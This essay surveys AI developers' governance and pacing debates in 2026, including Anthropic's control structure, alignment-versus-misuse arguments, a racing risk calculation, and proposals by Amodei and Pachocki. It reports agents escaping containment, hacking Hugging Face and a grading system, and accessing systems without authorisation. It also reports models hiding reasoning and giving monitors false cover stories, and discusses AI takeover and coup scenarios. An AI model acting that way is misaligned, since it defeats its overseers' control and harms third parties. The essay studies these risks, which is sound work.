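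Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but also leaves a small group in charge of decisions about safety and access. The protection matters if commercial pressure is the main threat to the company's safety work. The arrangement does much less to stop the founders from misusing their position.

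Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust, which weakens the trust as a check on the founders. He also thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The founders' need for employee support is itself a safeguard, at least while the company has many employees who are willing to disagree.

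When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors of the business. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose two founders have long held just over half of the votes through a special class of shares.

Formal control can also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it had the right to do. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. The employees had power that no legal document gave them, because OpenAI could not run without them. If AI could do their jobs, they would lose that power.

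Anthropic is working towards automating AI research. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as making AI that improves AI the core of its business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A share structure determines who can appoint and remove directors, but it doesn't show who could instruct thousands of automated AI researchers, whether anyone else would see those instructions, or which outsiders could inspect the results. Readers would need that information to judge the risk of a hidden loyalty.

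### When alignment helps the wrong people

The best-developed parts of Google DeepMind's plan could make this danger worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that successful alignment creates its own risk when AI is much better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Such an AI may take control from humanity if it is misaligned, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. But an aligned AI does what the people in charge of it want, and they could use it to dominate everyone else.

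They call both an AI takeover and a human takeover catastrophes, and use "misuse" for what any person does with the AI, including its owner. On this view, progress on alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but also removes one obstacle to a human takeover.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. This trade-off varies with the method and the circumstances, they argue, and some forms of alignment need not increase misuse. For example, an AI system trained to protect people from harm could refuse an owner who ordered it to hurt someone. They don't conclude that developers should give up on alignment. They recommend work on making models robust, on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned and, above all, on good governance.

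A takeover doesn't require AI that is aligned with its owner, which makes the trade-off less clear-cut. Forethought notes that a leader might stage a coup with a system that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed for a while, until the system took power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. An attempted coup could thus be an opportunity for a misaligned system, so even researchers who care only about misalignment have a reason to study coups.

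### Restricting access and spreading it

Shah and colleagues recommend limiting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes. This is sensible protection against terrorists and criminals, but it also lets the developer decide who gets the strongest AI, and the developer's own staff will probably have access. Releasing every model to the public would leave insiders with little advantage, but anyone could use the models for an attack.

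Forethought tries to avoid choosing between these dangers by treating each capability separately.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Cyberattack and defence | Those who protect critical systems at first, then more people |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors |
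| Political and business strategy | The public in most cases, or otherwise a range of staff, auditors, political parties and foreign governments |

The hardest case may be a general model that can do all four. A developer would have to let people use it for strategy but not for weapons, and safeguards of that kind can fail. Still, the table shows that access to a capability can be restricted without keeping it inside one company.

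Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, wants powerful AI to be much more widely distributed. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a world with one supremely powerful AI system, built by whoever got there first, with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He expects accidents and crimes in the plural world, as with earlier technologies. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want central control.

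In a later interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) adds that people who defend computer systems need good AI to find the weaknesses in those systems. He thinks that several competing companies are much safer than one, even if they keep their models closed, and that models anyone can download add further protection. He would like developers to use their AI systems to check one another's. He would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction.

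A reader of Naam's first essay replied that diversity isn't automatically good, giving the example of a world with many kinds of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, shares much of Naam's worry about power, since he expects superintelligent AI to end liberal democracy by default. But he argues that spreading such AI widely would increase the risk of catastrophe from competition, and he prefers to pause development.

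Whether wide access helps defenders depends on the kind of attack. Naam's case is strong for software, where defenders can find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. Amodei is more pessimistic about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to coordinate quickly. Naam's appeal to history is also limited, because societies recovered from the harm earlier technologies did but might not recover from a single engineered pandemic.

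His proposal also limits developers' power less than it seems to. Even if companies released every model to everyone, they could use each one privately for months first. Downloadable models also wouldn't give people the data centres needed to run millions of copies. Scott (2026) argues more broadly, in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, that both sides of the industry's argument point towards the same future.

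A similar conflict arises over whether careful companies should try to stay ahead. Scott Alexander has defended leaving room for a plan in which such companies build dangerous AI well before anyone else, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys hurry to get powerful AI first.

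That goes a little too far, because a company that let outsiders inspect its work while it was ahead would differ in practice from one that did not. But a company's belief that it is careful should count for little, because outsiders can't check its intentions the way they can check whether inspections happen.

Sharing dangerous capabilities with a few trusted parties seems the best available compromise, but someone has to choose those parties. If a company picks its own auditors and can dismiss them, its executives still control who sees what. A law could guarantee access for people the company didn't choose, but it would also give the government more power, and Forethought lists heads of state among the likely culprits too. Splitting that access between the legislature, the courts and independent auditors would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but it would also give more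 people the chance to leak or steal the model.

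## Whether frontier development should go ahead

The developers' overviews contain little about whether anyone should build a dangerous model, though nobody would have to decide who may use one if it were never built. In autumn 2026, after a serious incident at OpenAI, some of the developers' leaders began to write more openly about that question.

### The argument for waiting

In MIRI's reply to OpenAI's 2025 post, the author, who was not speaking for the whole institute, advised companies to wait until they could build superintelligence without risking human extinction. The author did not argue that people should never build it, and expected there to be other paths between never and as quickly as possible.

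OpenAI's alternative is to learn about safety through iterative deployment. People can learn from their errors only if they survive them, so a company that relies on this method has already assumed that no single step will be fatal. It has also assumed that weaker models will reveal what could go wrong with stronger ones. The two sides disagree about both assumptions.

MIRI also rejects the idea that a scientific approach requires building the technology first. Researchers can reason from evidence they already have. For example, many species of large animals died out around the time humans arrived in their regions, which shows that more intelligent creatures can easily destroy less intelligent ones. These extinctions are weaker evidence about AI, because humans evolved to compete for food and land, while developers train AI for other purposes.

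The reply's most specific objection is to OpenAI's plan to have AI help solve alignment. An AI system that could do that might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability would come first or how far apart they would be. In 2023, OpenAI warned that its techniques would not work for superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The 2025 post omits this warning. Its example of a method that scales is research from June 2022, a year before the warning.

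MIRI compares OpenAI's use of uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer, and to a 1997 Mobil advertisement about gaps in climate science. The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies played down the harm, while OpenAI openly says that AGI is dangerous. But in all three cases, companies treat missing knowledge as a reason to carry on. MIRI replies that the company should have to show that its product will not kill everyone.

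Others made similar demands in 2025. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it.

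Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had already noted that people who fear a catastrophic machine can try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building it. Grace thought the second response was obvious enough to deserve at least some consideration, especially while nobody knows how dangerous the machine would be.

All these proposals are weakest in their standard for ending the wait, because nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist, and scientists may never agree about it. A prohibition also needs somebody to enforce it on every capable company and country, and the developers base their case for building on the belief that nobody will.

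### The developers' case

None of the three companies sets out its argument formally, but their overviews rely on three premises:

1. If careful developers do not build AGI, others will.
2. The benefits of AGI are very large.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely than it would otherwise be.

If all three are true, a careful company has a good reason to build. The table shows how far each overview argues for them.

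| Premise | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others will build it | Asserted in half a sentence | Argued in part, from trends in computing power | Mostly assumed |
| The benefits are large | Stated briefly | Mostly assumed | Argued over five pages |
| A careful developer lowers the risk | Argued in part | Argued, with an objection | Mostly assumed |

OpenAI claimed in 2023 that nobody could stop development forever, and its only support was the size of the upside. The upside explains why people would want to continue, but not why governments could not prevent them. The word "forever" also makes the opposing view easier to dismiss, since most critics want development to wait only until certain conditions are met.

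Anthropic had a better argument in 2023, when it pointed to the rapid growth in computing power used for training. But companies decide how much to spend on computing, so they are partly responsible for the trend. The first premise has the same problem in general, since every developer is one of the "others" that the rest cite as a reason to continue. The premise can still be true for any one company, because the rest would probably carry on without it.

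The benefits are easier to accept, at least as possibilities. Amodei gives a personal reason for urgency: his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But large benefits do not by themselves justify haste. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If AGI would prevent every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. Even on that extreme assumption, and counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The second premise is therefore a strong argument against waiting forever but a weak one against waiting a year or two, provided that people can use the time to reduce the risk.

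On the third premise, OpenAI reports that its best safety work came from its most capable models, and Anthropic argues that useful safety research needs such models. Both claims support having careful researchers near the frontier, but they do not show that another company there makes the world safer, because that company may also speed up the others. OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. Anthropic acknowledged that its own work could speed up other developers. Google DeepMind's paper contains no argument that the company's presence at the frontier helps.

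### A rough test of the third premise

A small calculation shows what the third premise depends on. The numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a careless developer with no careful competitor would build AGI that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer then joins the race. It has an even chance of finishing first, and its AGI would be half as risky. If nothing else changed, the overall risk would fall to 15%, which is half of 20% plus half of 10%.

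But the newcomer also attracts investment and makes its rival hurry. AGI arrives *n* years sooner, so researchers have less time to make it safe. If each lost year multiplies the risk from both developers by *g*, then:

overall risk = 15% × *g*ⁿ

| Years lost | Overall risk if each lost year makes AGI 10% riskier | Overall risk if each lost year makes AGI 20% riskier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
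| 1 | 16.5% | 18% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 24.2% | 37.3% |

With the lower penalty, the careful developer helps as long as the world loses less than about three years because of it. The limit falls to about 19 months with the higher penalty.

The break-even point also depends on the careful developer's influence on its rival. Amodei hopes that a race to the top will make rivals' AGI less risky. If the careful developer's example makes its rival's AGI 20% less risky, the break-even point with the lower penalty rises from three years to about four and a half. If the rival ignores the example and the careful developer has only a one-in-four chance of finishing first, the break-even point falls to about 17 months.

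The 20% starting risk does not affect the break-even point. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AGI is should therefore agree about whether the newcomer helps, if they agree about the other numbers. They most need an estimate of how much time has been lost because of each careful developer, and none of the three overviews contains one.

The calculation also assumes the first premise, because somebody builds AGI soon in both of the worlds it compares. If governments could make every developer wait, joining the race would look much worse by comparison.

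### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environments meant to contain them, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a lawsuit against the companies, alleges that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them.

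The incident supports both sides of the argument about iterative deployment. It gave developers a warning with little harm, which is what OpenAI hopes iterative deployment will do. But the warning came from a test inside the company, not from a gradual public release, and it exposed poor supervision. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and detected this only after the hack.

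That commentary also discusses an open letter that asked people to prepare for pacing. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea within weeks.

### Pachocki's warning from inside OpenAI

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. He concludes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

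His reasoning is technical. Alignment training has to work in situations that did not come up in training, and researchers have no satisfactory theory to predict whether it will, so they depend on checking. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to train the model on how that reasoning looks, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

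Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning. This weakens the case for iterative deployment in particular, because a company can't learn much from a model's behaviour if it can't tell why the model behaved that way.

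Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence, since people will need powerful aligned AI to protect computer systems and stop rogue agents. He warns that this argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is serious in the short term, while critical software still has flaws that current models could find. Over a longer period, it could justify almost any speed, because each stronger generation of attackers creates a need for stronger defenders.

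Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in his essay that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He adds that this does not mean greatly accelerating the research is the right choice for the field as a whole. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

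In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz calls the essay probably the best account of the situation from inside a major developer. But he points out that OpenAI's default plan is still to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement. He also considers building an automated alignment researcher the worst possible plan for alignment, which is close to MIRI's 2025 objection.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

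Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about a week later. He had changed his view for two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

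He proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that each side complies.

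Amodei still rejects the 2023 call for a pause and compares alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. He believes one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk.

He has a point about laboratory research, but developers and governments could have used extra time to write testing rules, begin talks with other countries or improve computer security. During its own recent delay, for example, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and much of that work may not have depended on having a model capable of deception.

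The argument also leaves very little time when a pause would be neither too early nor too late. If models are worth pausing to study only once they can deceive people, the pause has to start when they are already becoming dangerous. By Amodei's September estimate, developers might have had less than a year between a useful warning and a possible disaster.

His second essay came out on 30 November. In it, Amodei outlines American legislation based on five principles:

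- risk assessments for advanced models
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of frontier development in general

He would also let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points.

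### Pacing, pausing and stopping

The companies and their critics often argue past one another because they are discussing different things.

Under pacing, developers keep training better models, but more slowly. Amodei says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. In a pause, developers halt some kind of work for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The 2023 open letter proposed a six-month pause. The prohibition proposed in 2025 would also be a pause, because it would end once there was scientific consensus and public support, though it might last for decades. Stopping means giving up the technology with no plan to resume.

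In 2023, OpenAI rejected only stopping development. Amodei goes further and calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

Only the first of these has much to do with feasibility, and it assumes that authoritarian states would continue no matter what they were offered. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats feasibility and desirability as separate questions. It is fairly pessimistic about restraint, more so about international agreements than about domestic regulation. But it warns against ruling out extraordinary efforts, since political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

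Amodei's own third step makes it harder to defend the claim that a pause is infeasible. If America and China could verify that each was pacing its development, they could probably verify a pause too. It may even be easier to detect a very large training run than to judge whether a company is conducting one carefully. The obstacle would then be agreeing to a pause, which might well be harder than agreeing to pace development because both countries would give up more.

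His third reason depends on a judgement that could change. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023 with its pessimistic scenario. But Amodei mentions this only briefly, and he names no test result or other evidence that would change the company's mind.

### What the companies have committed to

Many of the proposals of autumn 2026 ask somebody else to act. The table separates those requests from the measures that companies have adopted.

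| Measure | Who would carry it out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic | Adopted, and the evaluators have begun work |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to build its successors | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Delay to training the next model | Anthropic | In effect until at least January |
| Withholding further scaling "as needed" | OpenAI | Promised, with no stated trigger |
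| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies that signed a White House accord | Agreed voluntarily |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Developers in democratic countries | Proposed by Amodei |
| Mandatory safety bars for further development | Auditors, governments or international bodies | Proposed by Pachocki |
| A law based on five principles | The American government | Proposed by Amodei |
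| International coordination | Governments | Proposed by Amodei and Pachocki |

None of the adopted measures appears to bind a company by law. Mowshowitz suggests in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* that developers could change this by turning their promises to slow or stop into hard commitments under SB 53. This California law requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a clear trigger for slowing or stopping would bind them more in a framework than in an essay.

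Anthropic's measures are the most concrete. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which would continue if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

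The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended. If every model has to wait before it can help build the next one, the length of the wait limits how many generations of self-improvement can fit into a year. A 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations, while 60 to 90 days allows up to four to six.

Training now takes far longer than two weeks, so the required two-week wait adds only a modest delay to each generation of models. It would matter more if AI made the rest of the process very fast, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times also reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If so, a two-week wait would offset only a small part of the speedup.

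The White House accord covers more companies but commits them to less. President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September, the same day the administration announced an executive order on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules.

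The administration meant the accord to be voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei notes that the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such steps could help outsiders check whether companies are slowing down, but they don't require any company to slow down.

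### Two kinds of criticism

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak for the danger he describes. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful management can make the risks very small. He thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with current models, but says this does not show they would work for superintelligence.

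Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. If the company's best practices are still far from adequate, the benefit of spreading them doesn't make up for the harm of speeding up the race to superintelligence. Amodei accepts that a company can influence its rivals to some extent without being in the lead. In terms of the calculation above, Anthropic might keep much of its good influence from second place while leaving the world more time. A developer that took this seriously would aim to stay slightly behind, but would find it very hard to justify that to investors.

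Other critics doubt that Amodei should have so much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that when Anthropic called for a slowdown, it was ahead of its competitors, about to go public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down, because it keeps its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, both chief executives, responded favourably to the plan, which might reassure people who want coordination but worry those who fear a cartel.

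This is a good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown that the companies design themselves, but a weaker objection to steps Anthropic takes alone. Delaying its next model for six weeks gives its rivals time to catch up, so the delay is hard to explain as a way to protect its lead. Still, the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests that commercial pressure limits how far the company will go. Amodei may sincerely want to slow down and still do so only as much as his company can afford.

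Karpf's question about who should decide also applies to the critics' proposals. A government could set the pace, but the US government in 2026 preferred voluntary agreements. Until that changes, there may be no one to set the pace if companies don't.

### Employees and lawsuits

By November, some of the strongest doubts came from inside the companies. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

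The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or gave false "cover stories" to satisfy the people monitoring them. These accounts support Pachocki's concern about monitoring and go beyond it. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

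One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke out of a test and did harm without being publicly released. Internal models can also speed up research on their successors, and only a few insiders would be able to use the strongest AI. A company that stopped releasing models could therefore appear cautious while still racing to develop stronger ones.

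On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a court in San Francisco to halt frontier development. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing AGI itself. It was published the day after the filing, when no court had ruled on the claims.

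Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs rely partly on incidents. Besides the Hugging Face hack, they allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in the state of Georgia. These incidents caused much less harm than the catastrophes the plaintiffs fear would. They are better evidence that companies do not fully control their agents than that superintelligence would cause extinction.

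The plaintiffs also quote the executives' own warnings that these systems could cause catastrophic harm. In September, subscribers had sued some of the same companies, using public statements to allege that the companies had agreed to slow down. Company lawyers now have a reason to discourage frank statements about both the danger and slowing down. The lawsuits can't explain what the companies left out of the overviews they published in 2025, but they could make the next ones more guarded.

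### Whether leaders' essays fill the gap

Leaders of some AI developers have now published their views on slowing down. Pachocki and Amodei cover much that the 2025 overviews omitted. Both discuss racing and say that their own companies may need to hold back. Hassabis's July 2026 essay covers some of the same points, though it is not an official statement of Google's views.

The comparison that would answer MIRI is still hard to find. Pachocki does not estimate the risk of continuing at a slower pace or compare it with the risk of waiting. Amodei writes that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to, because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. The risk does depend on that, but the two sides dispute how much careful work can reduce it. If the best available methods would still leave a large chance of extinction, people would still have to ask whether to build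 AI.

Essays are also less connected to the engineers' work than a technical plan is. A chief executive can promise to stop without telling the safety team what to look for. Pachocki comes closest to connecting the two, because he draws a conclusion about how fast to scale from evidence about monitoring. But he does not say how unreliable monitoring would have to become before OpenAI stopped scaling further.

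Researchers already plant deliberate sabotage in tests to see how much of it their monitors catch. A technical overview would be a natural place to state the lowest detection rate at which the company would train a more capable model, and who outside the company would check the result. The authors could write such a rule without settling any political dispute about AGI, and they know more than their chief executives about what the tests can detect.
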